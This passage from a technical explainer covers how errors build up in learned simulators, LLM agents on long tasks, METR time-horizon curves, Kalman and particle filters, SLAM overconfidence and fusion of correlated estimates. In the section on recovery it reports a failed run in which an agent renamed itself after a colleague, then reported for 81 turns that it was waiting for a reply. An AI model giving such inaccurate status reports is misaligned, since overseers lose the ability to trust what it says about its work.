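Treating a model's errors as independent therefore makes long predictions look too safe if the model is consistently biased. A more accurate model also helps less than we might hope in an unstable system. At L = 1.1, halving the new error per step delays the total error from reaching a given size by only about seven steps. These figures assume that the robot takes no new measurements, since a new measurement would shrink the error.

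In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues carry this uncertainty forward by sampling. Their method, PETS, trains several neural networks on different resamples of the same data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the world, and disagreement between the networks represents missing knowledge.

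To judge a sequence of actions, PETS simulates many copies of the agent, called particles, starting from the current state. It samples each particle's next state from one network's prediction, then repeats this from the new state. The planner averages the reward over all particles, searches for a good sequence of actions, carries out only the first action and plans again from the new observation. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed about 1/8 as much experience as one leading method without a learned model, and 1/125 as much as another.

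PETS has two versions, which make different assumptions about how errors at different steps depend on each other. One picks a new network for each particle at every step, and the other keeps each particle with the same network throughout. Suppose L is 1 and each network has the same bias at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across networks. After 50 steps, particles that keep their network have a spread of 0.5, while particles that switch have a spread of 0.07 because the networks' biases partly cancel. Keeping the network is the safer choice when a bias is likely to persist. Neither version can detect a bias that all the networks share.

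### Language models that read their own mistakes

An LLM agent usually works from a growing record of its own earlier outputs, so its mistakes become part of its input. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen error rate. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

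Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the error rate in the history rose. The researchers set that error rate themselves, so unusually hard sums can't explain the result. This makes it stronger evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones than a correlation in ordinary logs would be.

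Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because they had been trained by reinforcement learning to get answers right, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Many newer agents also reason before they act, so they may be less prone to the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped less. The checks used up the context, and the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

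Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled it. They based these figures on other people's notes, without a controlled comparison, and an agent that repeats itself may instead be stuck on a problem it can't solve.

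In the running-total task, a Gemma3 model stayed accurate for longer when its context kept only the most recent turns, which removed older mistakes. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports the opposite from 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances. On the three tasks where the test varied the context, success fell faster with length when models had a carried-forward state and a short window of history than when they had the full history. The tasks may explain the difference. To update a running total, a model needs only the last total and the new number. In other tasks, the deleted text may contain what the model needs to notice and repair an early mistake.

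*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which a model makes every move in a separate call and receives only the current position. On a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, the model made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers didn't fix these moves, since the model usually gave the same wrong answer. With 13 checkers on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle this way. The paper's own method raised the success rate to 76%. When votes disagreed, it had the model predict eight moves ahead and combined predictions from overlapping starting points. Looking further ahead gave the model a chance to notice that a move caused problems later.

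Correct steps can also help later ones. When GPT-5.2 predicted the first move correctly, it tended to stay right over the next seven. This result pools many starting positions, so the pattern may be partly because easy moves occur together.

### Why success falls with length

Outside such experiments, researchers usually see only that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The 23,392-episode study by Khanal and colleagues shows that length by itself explains little. On software tasks, the average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document-processing tasks, which spanned the same range of human working time, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The tasks that take a person longest may not require the most steps, or the hardest steps, from an agent.

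Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses any coherent strategy, by measuring how mixed its recent tool calls were. Up to 19% of the strongest models' runs met their criterion. The measure could miss an agent that repeats one call forever, because that agent would have a very low score. Giving agents a memory of earlier work didn't improve results on long tasks for any of the ten models, and often made them worse.

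They blame positive correlation between errors for the steep decline, although, as shown earlier, it makes clean runs more likely if marginal success probabilities stay fixed. Four invented agents help to resolve the conflict. Each attempts runs of 20 steps:

- **Constant rate:** every step fails 5% of the time, independently.
- **Rising rate:** steps fail independently, 2% of the time in the first ten steps and 8% in the last ten.
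- **Mixed tasks:** every step fails 1% of the time on half of the tasks and 9% on the other half.
- **Feedback:** steps fail 5% of the time until the first error and 50% of the time afterwards.

| Agent | Hazard at step 1 | Hazard at step 20 | Average accuracy at step 20 | Runs with no errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | 5% | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| Rising rate | 2% | 8% | 92% | 35% |
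| Mixed tasks | 5% | 2.3% | 95% | 48% |
| Feedback | 5% | 5% | 67% | 36% |

Error-free runs disappear faster and faster only when the error rate rises from step to step, and in that case the errors are independent. When a pool mixes hard and easy tasks, the hazard (the chance that a run with no errors so far makes one at the next step) falls, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early and those that remain are mostly on easy tasks. Errors are positively correlated across this pool even though no error causes another.

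Feedback from earlier errors makes the steps dependent, but the share of runs with no errors is the same as with a constant error rate, because feedback starts only after the first error. Feedback does lower average accuracy at later steps. The two claims seem to conflict because adding feedback changes the marginal success probabilities, while the mathematical result holds them fixed. Feedback also reduces success on tasks that allow repairs, since an agent that could have fixed one mistake may not manage to fix five.

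Different tests separate the three explanations. Repeating the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Measuring accuracy among runs with no errors so far gives the hazard, and comparing the same step after correct and incorrect histories shows whether there is feedback from earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declined with length even after a correct history, and declined further after errors.

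Mittal's study is harder to interpret. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which the paper describes as a rising hazard. But the average appears to include steps taken after a first error, and accuracy can fall without a rise in hazard, as the feedback agent's does when it drops from 95% to 67%.

Mittal offers more direct evidence from a task in which an agent must follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 4 links, 87% of the time with 8 and 13% with 16. If longer chains only added steps, the hazard would be about 3% per step between 4 and 8 links and 21% between 8 and 16. However, the reported rates are all consistent with only 15 attempts each, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links (33%) than with 4 (7%), which couldn't happen if longer chains only added chances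 to fail. The paper's forecasts for other benchmarks also don't follow from its formula. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a 42% chance of completing 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is 2%.

Longer tasks may also involve different kinds of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks in controlled ways and collected more than 3,100 runs. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of failures. Such failures would raise the hazard even if individual actions stayed just as reliable.

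### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on task length come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that these results fit a constant hazard per minute of human working time. Success would then decay like a radioactive isotope:

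P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough given the noise, and took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed.

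Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1. Hamilton estimates k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord found this convincing, and in February 2026 he abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

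METR's own curve is a log-logistic, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets the steepness. Hamilton found that it fits about as well as the Weibull, with each curve the better fit for seven models. The table gives all three curves for an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, using round values for the steepness.

| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on an 8-hour task |
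| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree exactly at a 50% success rate but differ at 99%, which is closer to the reliability many jobs need. With parameters fitted to the data, Ord estimates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

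The hazard in these fits could fall even if agents don't become safer as they work. METR's data record whether each run passed, not when it went wrong, so the curves are based on comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks. Ord had already noted in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the pooled hazard fall even if it were constant within each task. Such a mixture can reproduce METR's curve exactly. If each task has a constant hazard, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution across tasks with mean 1/h, average success is 1/(1 + t/h), which is the log-logistic with β = 1.

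The same formula follows from a model with no hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt as a contest between the agent's skill and the task's difficulty, much as chess ratings treat a game between two players. If task length measures difficulty, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which equals 1/(1 + t/h). We therefore can't infer from a good fit how agents fail.

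Repeated attempts are more informative, and they show that difficulty varies a lot between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% success rate, only 1 in 64 would have six successes, and another 1 in 64 would have six failures.

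A customer-service benchmark that Khanal and colleagues cite has the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on 2% of them, but it did so on 25%.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of an AI's risk of failure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of human time, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of half-hour ones.

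Measurement problems can also flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. This noise mixes shorter and longer tasks, which makes success seem to decline more gradually. Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

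These objections also apply to the difference in k between humans and agents. Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at correcting errors, but the human results pool people of different ability, which would lower k even if nobody corrected anything.

The strongest agents are becoming too capable for current tests to measure reliably. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. A half-life is still a useful rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but an operator who needs 99% reliability still needs many trials on the tasks in question. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general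 theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Recovery

In the earlier Markov chain, an agent could go off track and still succeed. A similar model with three states shows how much the recovery rate matters. The agent is clean if everything it relies on is correct, contaminated if it is working from an undetected or unrepaired error, such as the wrong customer's record, and failed if it can no longer recover.

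Suppose a clean agent becomes contaminated with probability 5% at each step, and a contaminated agent fails with probability 10%. A contaminated agent recovers with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. If C, X and F are the probabilities of being clean, contaminated and failed, one step changes them to

C′ = 0.95C + rX

X′ = 0.05C + (0.9 − r)X

F′ = F + 0.1X

Starting from a clean state and repeating these updates gives:

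| Recovery per step | Steps | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| 10% | 50 | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| 50% | 20 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 50 | 63% | 5% | 32% |

The two agents make first mistakes at the same rate, and each has only an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without one. If success means ending the run with no uncorrected mistakes, better recovery raises the success rate from 29% to 63%. Halving the rate of new mistakes while keeping recovery at 10% would raise it only to 52%. Self-conditioning, in which an agent copies its earlier mistakes, lowers the recovery rate r.

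In this model, the failure rate can also rise without any change in the agent. With 10% recovery, a run that has not yet failed has no chance of failing at the first step, a 0.5% chance at the second and about a 2% chance at the tenth, after which the chance levels off at 2.2%. Failures take time to appear because the agent must become contaminated before it can fail. Someone who records only final failures could mistake this delay for a decline in the agent's performance over the run.

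How often real agents recover from errors is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

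In one run, for example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The record contained evidence of the mix-up, but the agent never used it.

These percentages are uncertain. Claude, the LLM that annotated the runs, rated its confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records, and a reader who knows that a run failed may find contradictions that would have looked unremarkable at the time. The sample also contains only failures. In 31% of the runs something flagged a problem, and no response removed the error, but runs in which a response worked would mostly have succeeded and been left out of the sample. We therefore can't estimate the recovery rate r from this study. That would require following both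 successful and failed runs from the moment an error enters.

In the study, restoring the agent's own state to a point just before the fault would have been enough to repair 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would probably have followed again.

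## Tracking a changing state over time

Errors in a learned simulator can build up because nothing corrects them. A robot moving along a real pavement can take new measurements, but those contain errors too, so its software has to weigh each one against its own prediction. The standard tool for this is a Bayesian filter.

The filter maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and revises it in two steps. The predict step applies a model of how the state changes, which usually spreads the belief out. The update step multiplies each state's probability by how likely the new observation would be in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which usually narrows the belief. The filter can then discard the old observations, as long as the future depends on the past only through the current state.

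Suppose the delivery robot's route passes through a gate that switches between open and closed with probability 10% at each step, and the robot's gate sensor is right 80% of the time. The robot starts 90% sure that the gate is open. Predicting lowers this to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the sensor then reads "open", the update raises it to 95%. A reading of "closed" lowers it to 53%, which leaves the robot less certain than before the reading. Updates reduce uncertainty on average, but a surprising observation can increase it.

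### A Kalman filter in one dimension

When the state is a position, the belief is often a normal distribution, which is fully described by a mean and a variance (or a covariance matrix for several quantities). The Kalman filter is the Bayesian filter for this case. If motion and measurements are linear and all errors are independent and normal with known variances, no other estimator has a lower mean squared error.

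Suppose the robot drives along a straight pavement. Each step adds an independent motion error with a variance of 1 m², and a satellite receiver then measures the position with an error variance of 2 m². If V is the variance after the last update, the next step is:

predicted variance M = V + 1

gain K = M/(M + 2)

new variance = (1 − K)M

The gain is how far the estimate moves from the predicted position toward the measured one, as a fraction of the distance between them. If the prediction is 10 m, the measurement is 12 m and the gain is 0.5, the new estimate is 11 m.

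The variance stops changing when 2(V + 1)/(V + 3) = V, and the only positive solution is V = 1. From then on, each prediction raises the variance to 2 and each update halves it again. The starting point soon stops mattering:

| Step | Known start | Starting variance of 100 | Known start, no measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 3 |
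| 4 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 4 |

Without measurements, the variance grows by 1 at every step and reaches 100 after 100 steps.

The formulas for the variance don't use the measured values, so this filter reports a variance of 1 whether the readings match its predictions or differ from them by 20 m. The reported variance can be trusted only if the engineer entered accurate noise variances and the errors are independent, as the filter assumes.

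### Independent errors and shared bias

Dead reckoning estimates a position by adding up measured movements, with no outside reference. Suppose a robot adds up 100 wheel measurements, each with a typical error of 1 cm. As in the learned simulator, independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is typically 10 cm (√100 × 1 cm), while a shared bias of 1 cm per measurement adds up to 100 cm.

Even a weak positive correlation between errors can substantially increase the total error. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 100 × (1 + 99ρ) cm². A correlation of 0.01 raises the typical total error from 10 cm to 14 cm, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 33 cm.

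Real wheels do produce shared errors. Borenstein and Feng (1996), in *Measurement and correction of systematic odometry errors in mobile robots*, studied robots that steer by driving two wheels at different speeds. The two main sources of error were unequal wheel diameters and uncertainty about the effective distance between the wheels. Because both stayed almost constant over long periods, it is dangerous to treat them as independent noise, but engineers can measure and correct them. A filter can also include an unknown bias as an extra state variable and estimate it from outside measurements.

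A constant bias is even worse in a sensor that measures acceleration, because the velocity error grows in proportion to time and the position error in proportion to time squared. In an example from USAFA ECE's course notes *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, an accelerometer has a constant bias of 0.02 m/s², which puts the position off by 1 m after 10 seconds and by 36 m after a minute.

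### Testing the reported variance

A filter is consistent if its errors average zero and are as large as its reported covariance implies. An overconfident filter reports a covariance that is too small, so later steps that use its estimate treat it as more accurate than it is. The small covariance also lowers the gain, which gives new measurements too little weight and makes the filter's errors harder to correct.

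Engineers use two standard tests. The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e

where e is the true state minus the estimate and P is the reported covariance. In one dimension, this is the squared error divided by the reported variance. Its expected value is the number of state variables.

The normalized innovation squared (NIS) is

NIS = yᵀS⁻¹y

where y, the innovation, is the measurement minus the filter's prediction of it, and S is the covariance the filter predicts for that difference. The expected value is the number of quantities measured. Computing NEES requires the true state, so engineers can use it only in simulation or with an external reference system, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains. NIS needs only the measurements, so a robot can compute it while it works.

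A high average in either test indicates overconfidence or bias, and a low one indicates too much caution. The pavement filter shows how the two tests differ. Once it has settled, it reports a variance of 1 and predicts innovations with a variance of 4. If the gain is fixed at 0.5 and the true measurement variance is R, the actual error variance is (1 + R)/3.

| Fault | Actual mean squared error | Average NEES | Average NIS |
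| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement variance is 8 instead of 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Measurement variance is 0.5 instead of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every measurement is 2 m too far ahead | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the last row, the estimate drifts 2 m ahead along with the measurements. Predictions and measurements then agree, so NIS looks perfect. A robot with one position sensor therefore can't use NIS to detect a constant offset in that sensor. Slowly changing offsets are a practical concern too. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) points out that satellite positioning errors are often correlated over time because atmospheric conditions persist.

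The average NEES will rarely equal its expected value exactly. If the errors are normal and the filter is consistent, NEES follows a chi-square distribution, and *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the resulting two-sided test. With 50 independent runs and one state variable, the average at a given step should fall between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests. Fifty steps from one run can't replace 50 independent runs, because a filter's errors at neighbouring steps are correlated.

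NIS is also easy to misread when the filter discards suspected outliers. Many trackers reject any measurement whose NIS exceeds a threshold, a practice called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual expected value doesn't apply to the measurements that remain. In one dimension, with a threshold that accepts 95% of measurements when the filter is correct, the accepted ones have an average NIS of 0.76. If innovations have three times the predicted variance, the accepted ones average 1.08, which is close to the value of 1 expected from a correct filter without gating. The rejection rate is a better clue, because it rises from 5% to 26%.

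A useless estimate can still be consistent, just as it can be calibrated. The robot that takes no measurements correctly reports a variance of 100 after 100 steps, so its average NEES is 1. Engineers therefore also need to check the size of the errors.

### Nonlinear motion

The Kalman formulas assume that the new state is a linear function of the old one, but a robot's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. Suppose the robot drives 10 m and its heading has a standard deviation of 30° around straight ahead. Any heading error, left or right, shortens its forward progress, so on average it ends up 8.7 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 1.7 m.

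The extended Kalman filter replaces each curved function with its tangent at the current estimate. The cosine is flat at zero, so this filter places the robot exactly 10 m ahead, and the uncertain heading adds nothing to the forward variance.

An unscented Kalman filter instead passes a few chosen points through the exact function. Here it might use three headings: straight ahead, with a weight of 2/3, and 52° to either side, with a weight of 1/6 each. This gives a mean of 8.7 m and a standard deviation of 1.8 m, close to the true values.

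A particle filter represents the belief with many simulated copies of the robot, like the particles PETS uses for planning. After each move, it weights each particle by how likely the new measurement would be if the robot were in that particle's state, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. The particles can represent uncertainty about which of two identical doorways the robot is at, whereas a single normal distribution would be centred on the wall between them. But the number of particles needed can grow very quickly with the number of state variables, and if none are near the true state, a good measurement may not help.

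### Why robot maps become overconfident

A robot in an unfamiliar place may have to build a map and locate itself on it at the same time, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The robot measures landmarks only relative to itself, so shifting or rotating the whole map, with the robot on it, wouldn't change any measurement. The measurements therefore can't reveal the map's absolute position or orientation.

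Julier and Uhlmann discovered that the extended Kalman filter can underestimate uncertainty. When a stationary robot measured a new landmark several times, the reported uncertainty about the robot's heading shrank, although these measurements provided no information about its heading.

In *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (2008), Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis proved why this happens. In two dimensions, measurements leave two directions of shift and one rotation undetermined. The filter's linearized model leaves only the two shifts undetermined, because it is linearized around a different estimate each time.

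Suppose the heading is off by a small angle δ and the landmark's estimated position is off sideways by s. At the first measurement, the filter estimates that the landmark is 10 m away, so the measurement gives a value for s − 10δ. By the second measurement, the estimated distance has changed to 10.2 m, so the filter treats the new measurement as a value for s − 10.2δ. Subtracting one value from the other appears to give δ. If the filter used the true distance both times, the two expressions would be identical and δ would remain unknown.

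The false information about heading then reduces the reported uncertainty of everything else on the map. Huang and colleagues show that assuming noisier measurements can't restore the missing direction, because the argument doesn't depend on the noise. They fix the problem by keeping the first estimate of each position when drawing tangents, so the 10 m in the example stays at 10 m. This probably makes the tangent less accurate when the first estimate is poor.

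Barrau and Bonnabel (2015), in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, instead change how the filter defines its error. With their definition, rotating the map has the same effect on the error whatever the current estimate. In each of 50 simulations, a robot drove ten times round a 15 m loop with 20 landmarks. The paper divides NEES by the number of variables, so a consistent filter should score about 1. Their filter stayed close to 1, while the extended and unscented filters were badly overconfident. In one run, the heading errors of both overconfident filters went outside the range that should have contained them 99% of the time. The unscented filter's failure suggests that approximating nonlinear functions more accurately isn't enough to prevent overconfidence.

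Two other filters in the comparison scored between 1 and 1.7. One took its tangents at the true state, which is impossible in practice. With 50 runs and three variables, a consistent filter should, in 95% of tests, score between 0.79 and 1.24 at a given step. Even these two filters were therefore probably somewhat overconfident at times.

The same mismatch affects legged robots and navigation with cameras and inertial sensors, according to *Affine EKF* (2024). *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework* (2025) says the mechanism behind the mismatch is still unclear, so engineers mostly design remedies case by case. Robots that exchange maps have a further problem if they don't know how their errors are correlated.

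### Neural filters

Neural networks can replace parts of a Kalman filter when its assumptions fail, but *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) notes that they don't naturally output an error covariance. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that such a filter is safe to rely on.

Mortada and colleagues tested both properties. In their filter, one network computes the gain and another estimates how much new noise each step adds to the covariance. The rest of the covariance comes from a standard formula that holds for any gain. Training penalizes both a large covariance and errors that are large compared with the reported covariance, so the filter can't score well by overstating its uncertainty.

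The simulated object moved at a nearly constant speed. Each measurement error came at random from one of two normal distributions, one with ten times the variance of the other. The test covered 1,000 runs of 150 steps at each of five noise levels. The average normalized estimation error squared (NEES) should be 2 because the state has two variables.

| Filter | Mean squared error, middle noise level | Average NEES, all five levels |
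| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalman filter told the noise variance at every step | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Kalman filter using one average variance | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Cholesky KalmanNet, an earlier neural filter | 0.08 | 3.2 to 27 |
| Recursive KalmanNet, the new filter | 0.06 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

The earlier neural filter was about as accurate as the ordinary Kalman filter here, but its typical errors were nearly four times as large as its reported covariance implied (average NEES of 27). Mortada and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the filter's training, which gave accuracy a weight of 0.95 and the covariance 0.05.

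The ordinary Kalman filter was consistent too, so the new filter's advantage is that it reduced the error without becoming overconfident. That advantage may not hold under other conditions. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Recursive KalmanNet*, Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025) changed the measurement noise between training and testing. The estimates remained nearly as accurate as the best possible Kalman filter's, but the learned covariances no longer always matched the actual errors. The main test also used noise that was independent from step to step, unlike the satellite errors that partly motivated the work.

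### Do approximation errors build up?

An exact belief is often too large to store. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, each of which needs a probability. A filter can save space by simplifying the belief after every update, for example by treating groups of variables as independent. Each simplification adds an error that carries over into the next belief.

In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) proved that these errors can stay bounded forever, provided the world is random enough to make old differences between the approximate and exact beliefs fade. They measure the error by relative entropy, which is zero when the two beliefs are equal and large when the approximate belief gives too little probability to states that are likely under the exact one.

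The minimal mixing rate γ measures this randomness. For any two starting states, each possible next state has two probabilities, one from each start. Adding the smaller of the two across all next states gives a total for that pair, and γ is the lowest total over all pairs. The robot's gate, whether open or closed, stays as it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The smaller probability is therefore 0.1 for each next state, so γ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

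Each prediction multiplies the relative entropy by at most 1 − γ, and updates don't increase it on average. If each simplification adds at most ε, the expected error is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

For the gate, the expected error can never exceed 5ε.

The guarantee applies to the error averaged over possible observations, so an unlikely observation can still cause a large error for a while. Suppose the exact belief gives a 10% chance that a person is behind a parked van, but the approximation gives 0.1%. If the robot then detects a sound that is 100 times more likely when someone is there, the exact belief rises to 92% and the approximate one only to 9%. If the process mixes, later predictions shrink the gap between the two beliefs.

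Large systems can also have a tiny mixing rate. For ten independent gates like the robot's, the combined γ is about 0.002, which raises the bound from 5ε to more than 500ε. Boyen and Koller show that the rate of 0.2 still applies if the approximate belief treats the gates as independent. The guarantee weakens quickly when the parts of a system influence each other.

They tested the method on a model of motorway traffic with ten variables in two loosely connected groups. Treating the groups as independent made each step about 15 times faster. The error averaged 0.0007 over 1,000 steps, peaked at 0.065 and showed no upward trend. The mixing rate could in theory be as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the error bound was 25 million times ε, far too loose to predict the actual error. The bound was more useful for comparing ways to group the variables. A grouping that ignored how the variables were connected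 had a much worse theoretical mixing rate, and its average error was 0.13, compared with 0.0006 for the two natural groups.

If the state never changes, γ is zero and the bound is uninformative. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) notes that this is true of deterministic systems in general. It applies to the office agent when it looks for a customer's record, because the right record stays the same throughout the run. Only observations can then correct the agent's errors.

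Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi prove in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) that observations alone can reduce the error from a wrong starting belief. The proof requires that any two different beliefs predict noticeably different observations. If the agent starts by treating all states as equally likely, the expected gap between its belief and the correct one shrinks exponentially, even if the state never changes. For a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, their upper limit on the gap falls by about 6% per step. Unlike Boyen and Koller's result, this one doesn't cover new errors at every step.

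Both results assume that the filter has the right model of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a condition under which errors stay under control even if the model is slightly wrong at every step:

(1 − a)(4 − 3b) < 1

Here a is the overlap between next-state probabilities, calculated the same way as γ, and b is the corresponding overlap between the observations expected in different states. In the paper's example, a is 0.71 and b is 0.32, which gives 0.88 and meets the condition. The robot's gate has a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, which gives 2.24 and doesn't meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the gate filter may still be stable.

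If the world doesn't change, no guarantee of this kind helps an agent that has ruled out the truth. If the office agent gives the right record a probability of zero, every update multiplies that zero, so the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

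## Combining sources that share errors

A Kalman filter becomes more certain with each measurement partly because it assumes that the new error is independent of the old ones. Agents often combine sources that break this assumption, such as two sensors in the same rain or two language models that were trained on much of the same text. If the sources share errors, the combined estimate looks more certain than it is.

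### Fusing two estimates

Suppose the delivery robot's camera and lidar each estimate the distance to a person with an error variance of 4 m². If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the average of the estimates has a variance of

(4 + 4 + 2ρ × 4)/4 = 2(1 + ρ)

With independent errors, this is 2. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 3.6, but a filter that assumes independence still reports 2.

A filter can allow for a correlation it knows, but often nobody knows it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives three examples: merging the outputs of separate tracking filters, sharing estimates across a decentralised network, and reusing an old map. For such cases it recommends covariance intersection, which needs no information about the correlation. Given estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the method picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

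1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) x₂/P₂)

where x is the fused estimate and P its reported variance. Fusion under independence uses the same formulas, except that both weights are 1. For several quantities at once, covariance matrices replace the variances, and the software usually chooses the w that makes the fused covariance smallest. In the robot's case, P is 4 whatever the weight.

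A short proof shows why this is safe. The error in x is a + b, where a = P w e₁/P₁ and b = P(1 − w)e₂/P₂, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two estimates. For any two numbers and any w strictly between 0 and 1,

(a + b)² ≤ a²/w + b²/(1 − w)

The average of the right-hand side is P²w/P₁ + P²(1 − w)/P₂, which equals P² × 1/P, or P. The mean squared error is therefore at most P, whatever the correlation. This guarantee requires P₁ and P₂ to be at least as large as the actual mean squared errors of their inputs, so covariance intersection can't correct an overconfident input.

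*State Estimation* (2026) explains that covariance intersection treats all sources as totally correlated, so it can't benefit from any independent information they contain. With two estimates of a single quantity, it can do no better than keep the more accurate one.

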